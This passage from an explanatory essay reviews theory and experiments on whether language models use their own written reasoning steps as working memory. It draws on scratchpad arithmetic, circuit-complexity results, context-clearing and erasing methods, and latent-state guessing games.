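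For example, a Tetris player who can't tell whether an L-shaped piece would fit upside down can turn it on the screen and look, instead of imagining it turning. A larger memory might make the imagined shape easier to hold, but the player would still have to turn it in their head while the piece kept falling. Kirsh and Maglio claimed that players solve some problems faster and more reliably by acting on the screen than by thinking alone. Later studies disagree about whether players do this more or less as they improve, so it is uncertain whether it is part of expertise or a habit that people grow out of.

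Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau (2016), in *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, studied a similar kind of help in arithmetic. They asked 52 students to add 11 single digits scattered at random. Sometimes the digits were on a sheet of paper and the students had to keep their hands flat on the table. At other times the digits were on wooden tokens, which the students could move. They did both tasks in silence and while repeating "the" to block the inner voice. The table shows how many sums they got right and the average time they took:

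| | Silent | Saying "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on paper, hands still | 56.0%, 38.1 seconds | 26.9%, 41.5 seconds |
| Movable tokens | 63.5%, 37.4 seconds | 44.6%, 51.2 seconds |

The digits stayed visible in both tasks, so the tokens stored no digits that weren't already on the paper. But students could push a token aside after adding it, and its new position recorded that they had dealt with it. They could also group tokens to make easier sums, such as 8 and 7 next to 9 and 6, which come to 30. A larger memory could replace pushing tokens aside, which only keeps one's place, but grouping them changes the calculation.

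The results fit the first use better. In silence, the tokens gave no reliable advantage (p = 0.086). They helped much more when the students couldn't use the inner voice, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). If arranging the tokens had made the sums much easier, it should have helped in silence too. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that the silent task may not have been demanding enough to show a benefit, but that is hard to believe when students got more than a third of the sums wrong even with the tokens.

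Another pattern suggests that the tokens saved memory. When the digits were on paper, talking increased the size of errors more for students who were more anxious about mathematics (a correlation of 0.41). With the tokens, there was no such relationship (0.01). Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues cite evidence that anxious thoughts take up working memory, which would leave these students with the least to spare.

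Persistence may account for some of the advantage. Students who were talking spent about ten seconds longer on each sum when they had the tokens, and Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues think that students without them were more likely to give up and guess. The students with the paper also couldn't point at the digits, which is known to help with counting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moving the tokens from the effect of pointing. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues suggest showing other people the final arrangement of tokens made by a student who got the sum right. These people would see the groups without having made them, so if they also added more accurately, the grouping would be part of the explanation.

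## How can a language model's written steps carry state?

A language model can use a written digit much as a person with a pencil does, because it rereads its own text before producing each new token. Each run of the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a selection rule picks either the highest scorer or a random token weighted by the scores. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that later runs read the tokens themselves, not the characters that display them on the user's screen.

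Let f(x) be the token that the selection rule picks after the text x. If x₀ is the prompt, then

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ followed by f(xₖ)

As with Turing's forgetful worker, nothing on the right-hand side comes from a private memory of earlier steps. The result depends only on the text, the model's parameters, fixed by training, and any random draw.

### Results that can only move upwards

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. At every layer, each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called its activations. At the bottom of the stack, this list encodes only the token and its place. Each layer then updates the list by attention: it reads the lists at the same and earlier positions, gives more weight to the relevant ones and combines them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define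 the calculation in full, but the pattern of dependence is simple. If h(i, ℓ) is the list at position i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) depends only on h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1)

The scores for the next token come from the list at the last position after the last layer.

A position never reads anything to its right, so its activations stay the same as the text grows. The software can therefore save what later positions will need in a key-value cache and calculate only the new position each time. Later positions can then use results the model worked out at earlier ones without writing them out. But each layer reads only from the layer below, so these results can only move to higher layers.

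Suppose a model with 32 layers works out a carry at layer 20 of some position. Later positions can read that carry only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 12 layers to use it, too few if the next calculation needs 15. If the model instead writes the carry as a token, the carry enters the next run at the first layer, and all 32 layers can use it.

The restriction seems to matter in practice. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified design by Yu and colleagues that also lets lower layers read higher-layer results from other positions. The change substantially improved accuracy on questions that require a model to look up one fact and use it to look up another.

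The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that a solver has to take in order because each needs the result of the one before. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) defines a similar quantity for a network: the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the last. In a transformer that writes nothing before its answer, this chain can't grow with the length of the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that a longer text makes the calculation wider, but only tokens that the model produces and reads back make it deeper. With L layers and T written tokens before the answer, information can pass through up to (T + 1) × L layers in a row. For 32 layers and 100 tokens, that is 3,232 layers.

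A written token conveys little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations at a single position may contain thousands of numbers. If the model scores "1" only slightly higher than "2" and writes "1", the text doesn't show how close the scores were. A token is enough to record a carry in addition, but not every kind of interim result.

The software can recompute everything in the cache from the text. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs relies on this. They imagine a machine that keeps only the tokens. It runs the whole network again to produce each new token, then erases the rest of that computation. This is slow, but it produces the same text. The values that Brauer and colleagues found at the positions of meaningless dots can also be recomputed by running the model again on the same question and dots. The text is therefore a complete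 state for the process, even when a reader can't see everything the model can derive from it.

### Writing out the sum

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad for 367 + 258 has four lines. Suppose the model has finished the units and has written

```
3 6 + 2 5 , 5 C: 1
```

It now has to write the next line, one token at a time:

| Token | Where the model can get it |
|---|---|
| 3 | Copy it from the line above, leaving out the 6 |
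| + | The line above has no more digits to copy from the first number |
| 2 | Copy it from the line above, leaving out the 5 |
| , | The line above has no more digits to copy from the second number |
| 2 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, of which this is the last digit |
| 5 | Copy the answer digit from the line above |
| C: | There are no more answer digits to copy |
| 1 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, of which this is the first digit |

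Most of the tokens are copies, and the only arithmetic is one small sum, 6 + 5 + 1, which the model needs twice. When it gets to the carry, it can either add the numbers again or reuse the 12 it computed a few tokens earlier without writing it down, if it has enough layers left above the one where the 12 appeared. The layout allows either method, so you can't tell from the text alone which one a model uses.

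Each line contains everything needed to continue, so a model that could see only the latest line would still get 625. This requires a lot of copying. For two numbers of n digits, the lines contain 3n(n + 1)/2 digits, not counting the carries, which is 18 for this sum and 630 for a sum of two 20-digit numbers. The shorter format described earlier, with one answer digit and one carry for each column, needs only 40 for the longer sum, but the model must find the right pair of digits in the original problem for every column.

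A scratchpad can also carry state without writing all of it out at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the simple computer that Turing based on his worker with a strip of paper. Each token records only what changed in one step: the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To find what is on the machine's current square, the model adds up the past movements to get the machine's position, then looks for the latest token written when the machine was in that position. No single token holds the whole state. In Levy and colleagues' terms, the text is a log from which the model rebuilds the state as needed.

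### Units first or hundreds first

How much information a model needs at each step of an addition depends on the order in which it writes the digits. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) observe in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that each step requires attention to only one digit from each number and a carry. This is true for numbers of any length if the model starts with the units.

A model that writes the units first doesn't even need to write the carries. Using the earlier symbols, in which aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in a column, yᵢ is the answer digit and cᵢ₊₁ is the carry going out,

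cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ > yᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A column produces a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it, because carrying takes ten away from the digit. For example, if the units column has 7 and 8 above an answer digit of 5, there must have been a carry, since 5 is less than 15. The answer therefore works as its own scratchpad, because the model can work out each carry from the digits already written and use it to compute the next digit.

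Writing the hundreds first is harder because the first digit can depend on the last: 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1,000. A person who works from the left can change a digit later, as in the running total of 500, 610 and 625, but a model can only add to the end of its text. To get the first digit right, it has to compute any carry internally before writing that digit.

A model can tell whether a column receives a carry by finding the nearest column to its right whose two digits don't add up to 9. If they add up to 10 or more, there is a carry. If they add up to less than 9, or no such column exists, there isn't. With random digits, only one column in ten adds up to 9, so checking the neighbouring column is enough 90% of the time, and checking the nearest two is enough 99% of the time. Attention is well suited to finding the nearest position of a certain kind, and Amiri, Huang and colleagues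 (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that transformers can in principle add long numbers without writing any steps. So a model can write the hundreds first, but it has to consult more of the problem at once. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a general benefit of written steps that they reduce the number of tokens a model has to attend to at a time.

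The evidence on digit order is mixed. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* found that models trained from scratch learned addition from fewer examples when they wrote the answer in reverse. Dalton's Olmo models, which had already learned from ordinary text, did worse when they wrote it in reverse. The smaller state may therefore make addition easier to learn but not help a model already trained on the usual order.

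### Five cups

Addition is a poor test of whether a model needs to write anything, because it has a short cut. Theorists prefer a problem that seems to have none. Suppose somebody has five cups in a row and gives a list of shuffles:

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and third | E A B C D |

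The order of the shuffles matters. If the first two had been applied in the opposite order, the arrangement after both would have been A E B C D instead of E B A C D.

Someone who goes through the list in order takes one step per shuffle. Many workers can finish faster, because any two neighbouring shuffles can be combined into a single equivalent one. With eight shuffles, four people can combine a pair each, two can combine the results, and one can combine the last two. That takes three rounds, and 1,000 shuffles take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

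A fixed number of rounds is sometimes enough. If every shuffle moves the last cup to the front, a model only has to count the shuffles, which attention can do over a whole text at once. Even arbitrary shuffles of four cups can be broken into a fixed number of counting stages. This method fails with five cups, and most theorists believe that no other method with a fixed number of rounds would work either.

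*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states this belief in terms of circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of logic gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length and a single gate can check whether most of its inputs are on. In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds did above. Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Nearly everyone in the field expects them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

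The difficulty disappears once the model writes the arrangement after each shuffle. At each step, it reads the latest arrangement, finds the next shuffle on the list and applies it, and none of this gets harder as the list grows. Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction that does this for any process with a fixed number of possible states. The model uses the length of its own text to find its place on the list. If it has written the results of 17 shuffles, it needs the 18th.

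### What the theorems prove

The effect of writing depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
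| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

The first row comes from earlier work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps put them inside TC⁰. The last row is Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem. Both their limits and their constructions let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to tell the positions apart. The constructions also need a slight change to how the network rescales its activations, and idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. The Turing machine construction also needs attention that leaves out the current position.

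Li and colleagues instead keep the precision constant, as it is in real models, but let the lists of activations grow in proportion to log n. They also allow a different model for each input length. A transformer that writes T tokens can then reproduce any circuit with T gates. For each gate, the model uses attention to fetch the two input values, computes the output and writes it as a token. The circuit may be thousands of gates deep, but the model only has to compute one gate at a time. Li and colleagues describe writing each output back as resetting its depth to zero.

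They also explain why a short chain adds little. Suppose each token can be only 0 or 1. Ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide circuit can try them all at once, without waiting for one token before considering the next, and keep the one the model would have written. If the number of tokens grows only with log n, the number of possible chains stays manageable. A thousand tokens can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, which is too many for any practical circuit to try.

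These results show that some transformer can solve a problem by writing steps. He and colleagues instead ask what any given transformer can do without the content of its steps, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed-depth circuit can achieve on it. Replacing a model's written steps with text that doesn't depend on them, such as filler or a copy of the question, keeps the model's accuracy at or below this ceiling. This is because the replacement and the final answer together take only a fixed number of runs, and a fixed number of fixed-depth circuits in a row is still a fixed-depth circuit.

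For long lists of shuffles of five cups, restricted to the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, He and colleagues show that a model without written steps can do practically no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This result must again assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem perfectly. In line with the theorem, the small models they trained got every list right with written steps and about one in 60 without them.

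A second theorem is that the written steps must bring the answer within reach of a shallow calculation, because the model produces its answer in one run after the last step. In the five-cup case they clearly do, since the last arrangement is the answer. The same requirement applies to less orderly problems, but the theorem doesn't require the steps to be readable or to describe honestly how the model reached its answer.

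### Blank tokens and repeated layers

If written steps helped only by giving a model more computation, blank tokens should help just as much. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if the number of blank tokens can be any fixed power of n. They again assumed idealised attention and a small change to the rescaling.

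Blank tokens give a model space to work in parallel. To find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, for example, a model can use n³ blanks and check a different set of three at each blank's position, all at once. But because every token is known in advance to be a blank, the model processes them all in one run, and no blank can carry a result from a late layer back to the bottom one. No number of blanks helps with the five cups unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

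The theorem is about what happens as the chain gets longer while the number of layers stays the same. It is consistent with Brauer and colleagues' finding that dots helped DeepSeek V3 with chains of equations. A stack of layers can handle a certain number of dependent steps, and extra positions may help a model use those layers better.

Merrill and Sabharwal also found that a model can get more depth without writing anything meaningful by running the text through the same block of layers several times. If the number of repetitions grows with log n, a transformer with enough blanks can solve every problem in a larger class, TC¹, which includes the five cups. That fits the pairing method, which needed ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. So a model needs some way to use a late layer's result at an early layer. Standard models do this by writing a token, but repeating layers also works.

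### How many steps are enough?

The theorem for the five cups shows that n written steps are enough, but not that the model needs that many. *Reasoning about Reasoning* notes that researchers have proved few lower bounds on the number of steps. One follows from the argument about short chains, which shows that the number of steps must grow faster than log n if a problem lies outside TC⁰. For 1,000 shuffles, log n is about ten, far below the 1,000 steps known to be enough.

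Amiri and colleagues closed the gap by making a stronger assumption about attention. They assumed that each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) reads only the position that matches best. They then proved that for any problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, the model either needs no written steps or needs a number that grows at least in proportion to the input length. This rules out intermediate rates, such as growth with the square root of the input length.

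Their proof fixes part of the input so that the attention heads attend to it. Each activation then depends on only a small, constant number of the remaining input symbols. If the written text is short compared with the input, fixing those few symbols for every written token determines the whole text and the answer, while part of the input can still vary. This is impossible when the answer depends on every symbol. For example, nobody can work out where shuffled cups will end up if one shuffle is missing from the list.

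The five cups belong in the second group, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved belief about TC⁰ and NC¹. But it assumes a less realistic kind of attention, since real attention can average over many positions. "In proportion to" also leaves some room for shorter texts. Parity, one of the simplest problems in the second group, asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on it, the models still succeeded if they wrote only about every third partial result.

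Amiri and colleagues proved that multiplying two numbers and finding the median of a list also need a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. Addition doesn't, so in theory a model could work out 367 + 258, or a sum of any length, without the scratchpad.

### From possible models to trained ones

The constructions show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal say of their own results. A model may never learn to track the cups even if some choice of parameters would let it. Their limits on what a transformer can do, however, apply to every model that meets the assumptions, however it is trained.

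Parity shows how large the gap can be between what transformers can compute and what they learn. It is in TC⁰, and theorists have built transformers that solve it without writing anything. Yet Amiri and colleagues report that transformers consistently fail to learn it for long strings unless they write partial results. One explanation is that changing any single symbol changes the answer, and training rarely finds the very precise parameters that such a function requires. With written steps, each token depends on only a few others, which is much easier to learn. Written steps may therefore help even with tasks for which they aren't necessary under the theorems about depth, and this probably explains the scratchpad's success with addition better than those theorems do.

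The theorems also describe inputs that grow without limit, so they have little bearing on short problems. A model with 32 layers may well track three shuffles, or 30, in a single run. The small models tested by He and colleagues could follow about eight shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, without writing out steps.

Long problems cause another difficulty, because the constructions assume that attention never picks the wrong position. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a real transformer can approximate this for texts of a given length, but that the approximation breaks down as the text gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested three reasoning models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks and found that accuracy fell as the tasks got longer, even though the steps got no harder. They attribute this to small errors in attention that build up over the text. The model has to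 find the right carry among hundreds that look the same, even though written carries don't fade as rehearsed digits do.

The theorem about replaced steps by He and colleagues covers every trained transformer, so it avoids the problem of learning. But it is useful only when someone knows the limit on what a model can compute in one run, and nobody knows that limit for the mathematics problems that developers use to test their models. If a model fails such a problem without its written steps, the problem may need more serial depth than one run can provide, or the model may never have learned to solve it without writing steps.

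## What shows that models use what they have written as memory?

Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use what they have written as memory, because the theorems only show what a transformer could do with a written record. A model may need its written steps without using the values in them, so the most direct test is to change a value and see whether the later steps change to match.

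### Changing one number

Zhu and colleagues, who altered the carry in 8493 × 7, ran the same test on nearly ten thousand multiplications. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and trained it further on two tasks: long multiplication, and finding the route with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top left.

For each cell of the grid, the model writes the best total for reaching it. This is the cell's own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left. Here is the corner of one grid:

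```
Numbers        Best totals
15  5 59        15  20  79
41 61  7        56 117 124
98 60 34       154 214 248
```

Without written steps, the model struggled to multiply three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, but with them it was almost always right.

For the test, Zhu and colleagues replaced one number in the model's steps with a false one of the same length. They deleted everything after it and let the model continue. A trial counted as a success if the final answer was the one that should follow from the false number. When the model was multiplying two four-digit numbers, this happened in 7,383 of 9,999 trials, or 74%. The other 2,616 went wrong in several ways:

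| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| The model took a short cut and ignored the written value | 1,291 |
| It added up the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| A partial product did not match the digits written for it | 496 |
| It copied a partial product wrongly | 6 |
| Something else | 56 |

The model mostly took shortcuts when it multiplied by 0 or 1, where it can write the product without looking at the carries. The addition errors are harder to interpret. The model rarely made mistakes with its own steps, so the altered numbers probably disturbed the addition, perhaps because the model was still relying partly on the original ones. The 74% is also a little inflated, because some of the altered numbers were final products that the model only had to copy as its answer.

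The success rate was higher for the grids, but some of those successes were easy too. Changing the 56 above to 58 should raise the corner total from 248 to 250, but changing the 20 to 28 should leave it at 248, because the best route goes through the 56. A model that ignored the 28 would therefore still give the predicted answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested which parts of the text the model needs. They shortened lines such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" to "3*8 4 2". A model trained on the short lines multiplied about as well as one trained on the full lines, and sometimes better. The word "carry" adds little because the number's place in the line already identifies it as the carry. But the model had learned the short form from the start, so the result doesn't show that the words were useless to the model trained with them.

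In another version, a single special token stored each digit together with its carry, and accuracy again hardly changed. But when Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring cells of the grid, the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one stored value and the next, instead of one, and it got almost none of the larger totals right. So how the model stores a value seems to matter less than how much it has to compute before storing the next one.

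### Finding the next item

Changing a value can show that later steps depend on it, but not how the network uses it. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) worked out how it does in *Iteration Head*, for transformers with only two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained these models to go through a list and write an updated result after each item. In one task, parity, the model should write 1, 1, 0, 1 for the list 1 0 1 1, where 1 means the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 means it is even.

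Suppose the model has written the first two results. The list takes up positions 1 to 4, a marker at position 5 shows where it ends, and the latest result is at position 7. The model produces the next result as follows:

1. The head in the first layer finds the marker and reads its position, 5.
2. The rest of that layer works out 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the model needs the third item.
3. The head in the second layer fetches the third item, which is 1.
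4. The rest of that layer combines it with the latest result, also 1, and gets 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. Pan and colleagues describe such heads as looking back at earlier results, but these models don't have to fetch the latest result, because the network is already working at its position. The second head fetches the next item of the input instead. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for the five cups determines its position in the input in much the same way, from the length of the text. Cabannes and colleagues' models learned to do this from examples.

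Two further experiments support this account. Accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues blocked every connection except the two that the heads need, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either of those two. They also took a model that had learned only to copy lists and retrained the last part of its second layer on parity, and it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. Copying requires the same search for the next item but no calculation, so the model seems to have kept its search method and learned only a new rule for updating the result.

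A transformer with one layer also wrote correct parities, but it must have used a different method. Models with a very small network did better on parity for lists of up to 32 items when they wrote no steps, because counting the 1s was easier for them than working out positions.

Such mechanisms are harder to trace in larger models. Pan and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Dutta and others, which found early-layer heads in a Llama-2 model that move information while it answers multi-step questions. Dalton's test of Olmo, a model with seven billion parameters, gives more direct evidence about written values. Olmo became much less accurate when Dalton hid both statements of a carry.

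### Clearing the page

A model can normally reread everything it has written, so it is hard to tell how much of that text it uses. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) removed earlier text at intervals. In their main experiment, the model writes about 8,000 tokens, then the software starts a new context containing only the question, the first hundred tokens (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, the software resets the context again, and this repeats until the total reaches 24,000.

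The software also throws away the cache and recomputes the activations for the passage it keeps. The old activations could have carried information from the deleted text that the remaining tokens don't contain, but the new ones depend only on the remaining text. The model is therefore in much the same position as Turing's forgetful worker, except that its note is the last few pages of its working.

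Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, in this way on competition mathematics. It matched or slightly outperformed a version trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. A version trained to write only 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse, so the model benefited from writing more even though it never saw the whole text at once.

Two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, needed no special training to keep nearly all of their accuracy when the software cleared the text every 16,000 tokens. They did worse when it cleared the text every 8,000.

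Aghajohari and colleagues tested how long the kept passage has to be by varying it from 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, in rounds of 8,000 tokens. The R1-Distill models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, did about equally well at every length tested on mathematics, science and programming questions. Qwen3 did worse on mathematics and programming when the passage was shorter. It had been trained on much longer texts and wrote more on those questions, so it may have relied on having more of its earlier text available.

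A passage of 1,000 tokens can still hold a great many interim results. Aghajohari and colleagues compare 8,000 tokens to about 20 pages of a textbook, which would make 1,000 about two and a half pages. The results could also have another explanation, because a model that loses track of its reasoning can start the problem again, and several fresh attempts might work as well as one long one. A test that carried nothing forward between rounds would show how much of the benefit comes from memory.

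Crosswords are a better test because the solver needs words it found much earlier. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well on small puzzles (7 × 7) when their old text was cleared as when it wasn't, but clearing made them do worse on larger ones (14 × 14). The obvious explanation is that clearing removes any word the model hasn't copied into the text that is kept. A larger grid has more words to copy, and these models weren't trained to decide what to keep.

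In the related InftyThink method, the model writes a summary of its reasoning and continues from it, instead of keeping the most recent text. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops the method with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

### Erasing finished work

Older text is sometimes more useful than the most recent text. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to mark work they had finished with. The model writes one marker before a piece of working, another between the working and its result, and a third after the result. Software then deletes the working and the markers but leaves the result.

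For example, to find out whether a set of conditions can all be true, a model might suppose that A is true and work through the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it needs to keep only the conclusion that A is false.

Yang and colleagues also give an exact definition of what a safe deletion must preserve. Let f(x) be the token the model picks after the text x, and let s(x) be the shortened text. Then

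f(s(x)) = f(x)
if s(x) = s(x′), then s(x followed by y) = s(x′ followed by y)

The first condition is that the shortened text leads to the same next token as the full text. The second is that if two texts shorten to the same thing, they still do so after the same tokens are added to both. When both conditions hold, nothing deleted can become important later. A third condition is that shortening the text again changes nothing. In Nye and colleagues' layout for 367 + 258, for example, everything but the latest line can be deleted.

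The best-known task in the experiments was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about a row of houses reveal who owns the fish. The hardest version had five houses and five attributes, such as colour and nationality. Models with 25 million parameters solved these percentages of new puzzles:

| Houses × attributes | Ordinary scratchpad | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 × 4 | 34% | 100% |
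| 5 × 5 | 25% | 97% |

The difference is mostly due to limited space. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the full working for a 5 × 5 puzzle could run to 151,192. With erasing, the longest text was 3,335 tokens. The low scores therefore show only that these models ran out of room, not that old working confuses a model. The 97% score is more informative about memory, because the models reached the answer after losing nearly all of their working. As in the clearing experiments, the software recomputes the cache for what it keeps, so the kept results can't contain hidden traces of the deleted steps.

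In a separate experiment with logic problems, the models had room to keep everything they wrote. Those that erased text still learned with less computation, which is not surprising, since each new token had less text to attend to.

Yang and colleagues could produce the training examples with a program that tracked when each piece of working was finished. In ordinary reasoning, it is much harder to tell when a piece of working is finished, because a discarded idea may turn out to be useful. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasing with a separate memory that the model can read from.

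### Outdated values and mistakes

A scratchpad that keeps everything also keeps values that are no longer correct. If a model adds 367 and 258 from the left and writes "total 500", "total 610" and "total 625", its text contains three totals, and the model has to use the last one.

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for cases where earlier memories get in the way of later ones, as when someone types an old password. *Unable to Forget* (2025) argues that such interference limits language models' working memory in a way that context length doesn't explain. Nye and colleagues' scratchpad could cause it, since the carry on every line has the same label, "C:". Erasing outdated carries would help. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that models may reason better with shorter texts because they learned mostly from short ones.

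Written mistakes last as well. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, cite studies of mathematics and other multi-step problems in which the steps after an early error were consistent with one another and reinforced the error. They describe the process roughly as

eₜ₊₁ = J × eₜ + new error

where eₜ is the error at step t and J says how strongly the next step depends on it. Cai and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking about errors, since most reasoning isn't a series of numbers. It is easy to apply to written numbers, though. In a running total, J is 1, so a total that is wrong by 10 stays wrong by 10. If each step triples the previous result, J is 3 and the error grows. In the grid above, the false 28 has no effect on the total below it, because the model takes the larger 56 instead, so there J is 0.

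In most of Zhu and colleagues' successful trials, the model continued from a false number even though the original problem was still there to check against. This is what one would expect from a model that uses its text as memory, but such a model will also pass on its own mistakes.

Reasoning models often do go back and check what they have written, but checking can lead them to abandon a correct answer. In one of Aghajohari and colleagues' experiments, whenever an R1-Distill model finished early, the software replaced the ending with the word "Wait" and made the model continue. On one geometry problem, the model correctly answered 113 and confirmed this after each of the first two interruptions. After the third, it reopened parts of the problem that it had already settled and ended with 15. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this treatment lowered the accuracy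 of the smallest model from 29.3% to 24.6% and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 54.4% to 50.1%, but raised that of the largest model from 68.9% to 70.2%.

### When the text makes no difference

Boman points out that later computation may ignore what a model has written, and proposes testing this by asking the same question several times with different text before the answer: no text, the model's own steps, correct steps from elsewhere, steps with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the small error changes the answer and the irrelevant text doesn't help, the model is probably using the values in the text. If all the versions lead to the same answer, their content probably doesn't matter. The shortcuts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment show that both can be true within a single calculation.

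Pan and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models could still get the right answer when the worked examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, as long as the examples were coherent. But those examples were about other questions, and the models may well have relied on the steps they wrote themselves for the question they had to answer. The studies are therefore better evidence about what models learn from examples than about how they use interim results.

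According to Pan and colleagues, an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and others (2025) found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. They brought much smaller gains elsewhere, and sometimes did harm. This is roughly what we would expect if the steps work as memory, because a question that asks for a single fact may have no intermediate result to store, and whatever the model writes first could be irrelevant to the answer. The experiments with altered numbers and erased working used tasks with well-defined intermediate results, so they provide little evidence about whether models use their writing as memory when producing an essay or a legal opinion.

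Unchanged answers are also harder to interpret than changed ones. The R1-Distill models did about as well when they kept only the last 1,000 tokens of each round, but they may have used the earlier text before the software removed it, just as a person adding in columns no longer needs a carry once the next column is done. A model that checks its work might also notice a false number, correct it and give the original answer, which would make it look as if it had ignored the number.

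## What can a model hold without writing it down?

If somebody asks a language model to think of a number and keep it secret, the conversation contains no number for later runs to read, so anything the model holds must be in its activations. In experiments looking for such unwritten state, models have mostly failed to keep secrets but have become much better at solving problems without writing any steps.

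### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a guessing game. The user asks the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. In the next reply, the model claims to have done so, and the user then asks whether the number is, say, 4. Each conversation contains only one such question, and Huang and colleagues ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers.

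Nobody can see which number a model has chosen, if any, but its answers should add up. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model chooses i. An honest player says yes to i only after choosing i, so

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

This holds even for a player who strongly prefers some numbers. But seven of the 17 models never answered yes, and eleven had totals below 0.05. When models did answer yes, it was most often to 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

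Huang and colleagues think that the models had no number in mind and were judging how likely a guess was to be right. With ten numbers, "no" is usually the right answer. One version of GPT-4o roughly fits this explanation, as its total fell from 2.18 with three numbers to 1.09 with ten and 0.08 with 20. However, its total was 0 with two numbers, where a guess is most likely to be right.

A total far from 1 is good evidence that the model isn't honestly reporting a fixed choice, but a total near 1 is only weak evidence that it is. A model that always said yes to 7 and no to every other number would score exactly 1 without remembering anything. When Huang and colleagues made the same GPT-4o choose its tokens less randomly, its total was 0.985, because it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%.

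Such a habit may be the most a model could have in this game. The text before the question is always the same, and the network computes the same activations from it, apart from tiny numerical differences. If those activations contained a chosen number, it would be the same one in all 2,000 conversations. A person can think of 4 today and 9 tomorrow in response to the same words. A model could vary its choice only through the random selection of tokens, and here it can't write the number down.

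The game therefore tests whether a model commits to an arbitrary choice, not how much its activations can hold. Brauer and colleagues' experiment with dots shows that a model can hold an unwritten value when the question determines that value. But this is hard to test from the answers alone, because a model asked to think of 7 × 8, and later asked whether the result is more than 50, can work it out again.

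### Keeping a secret

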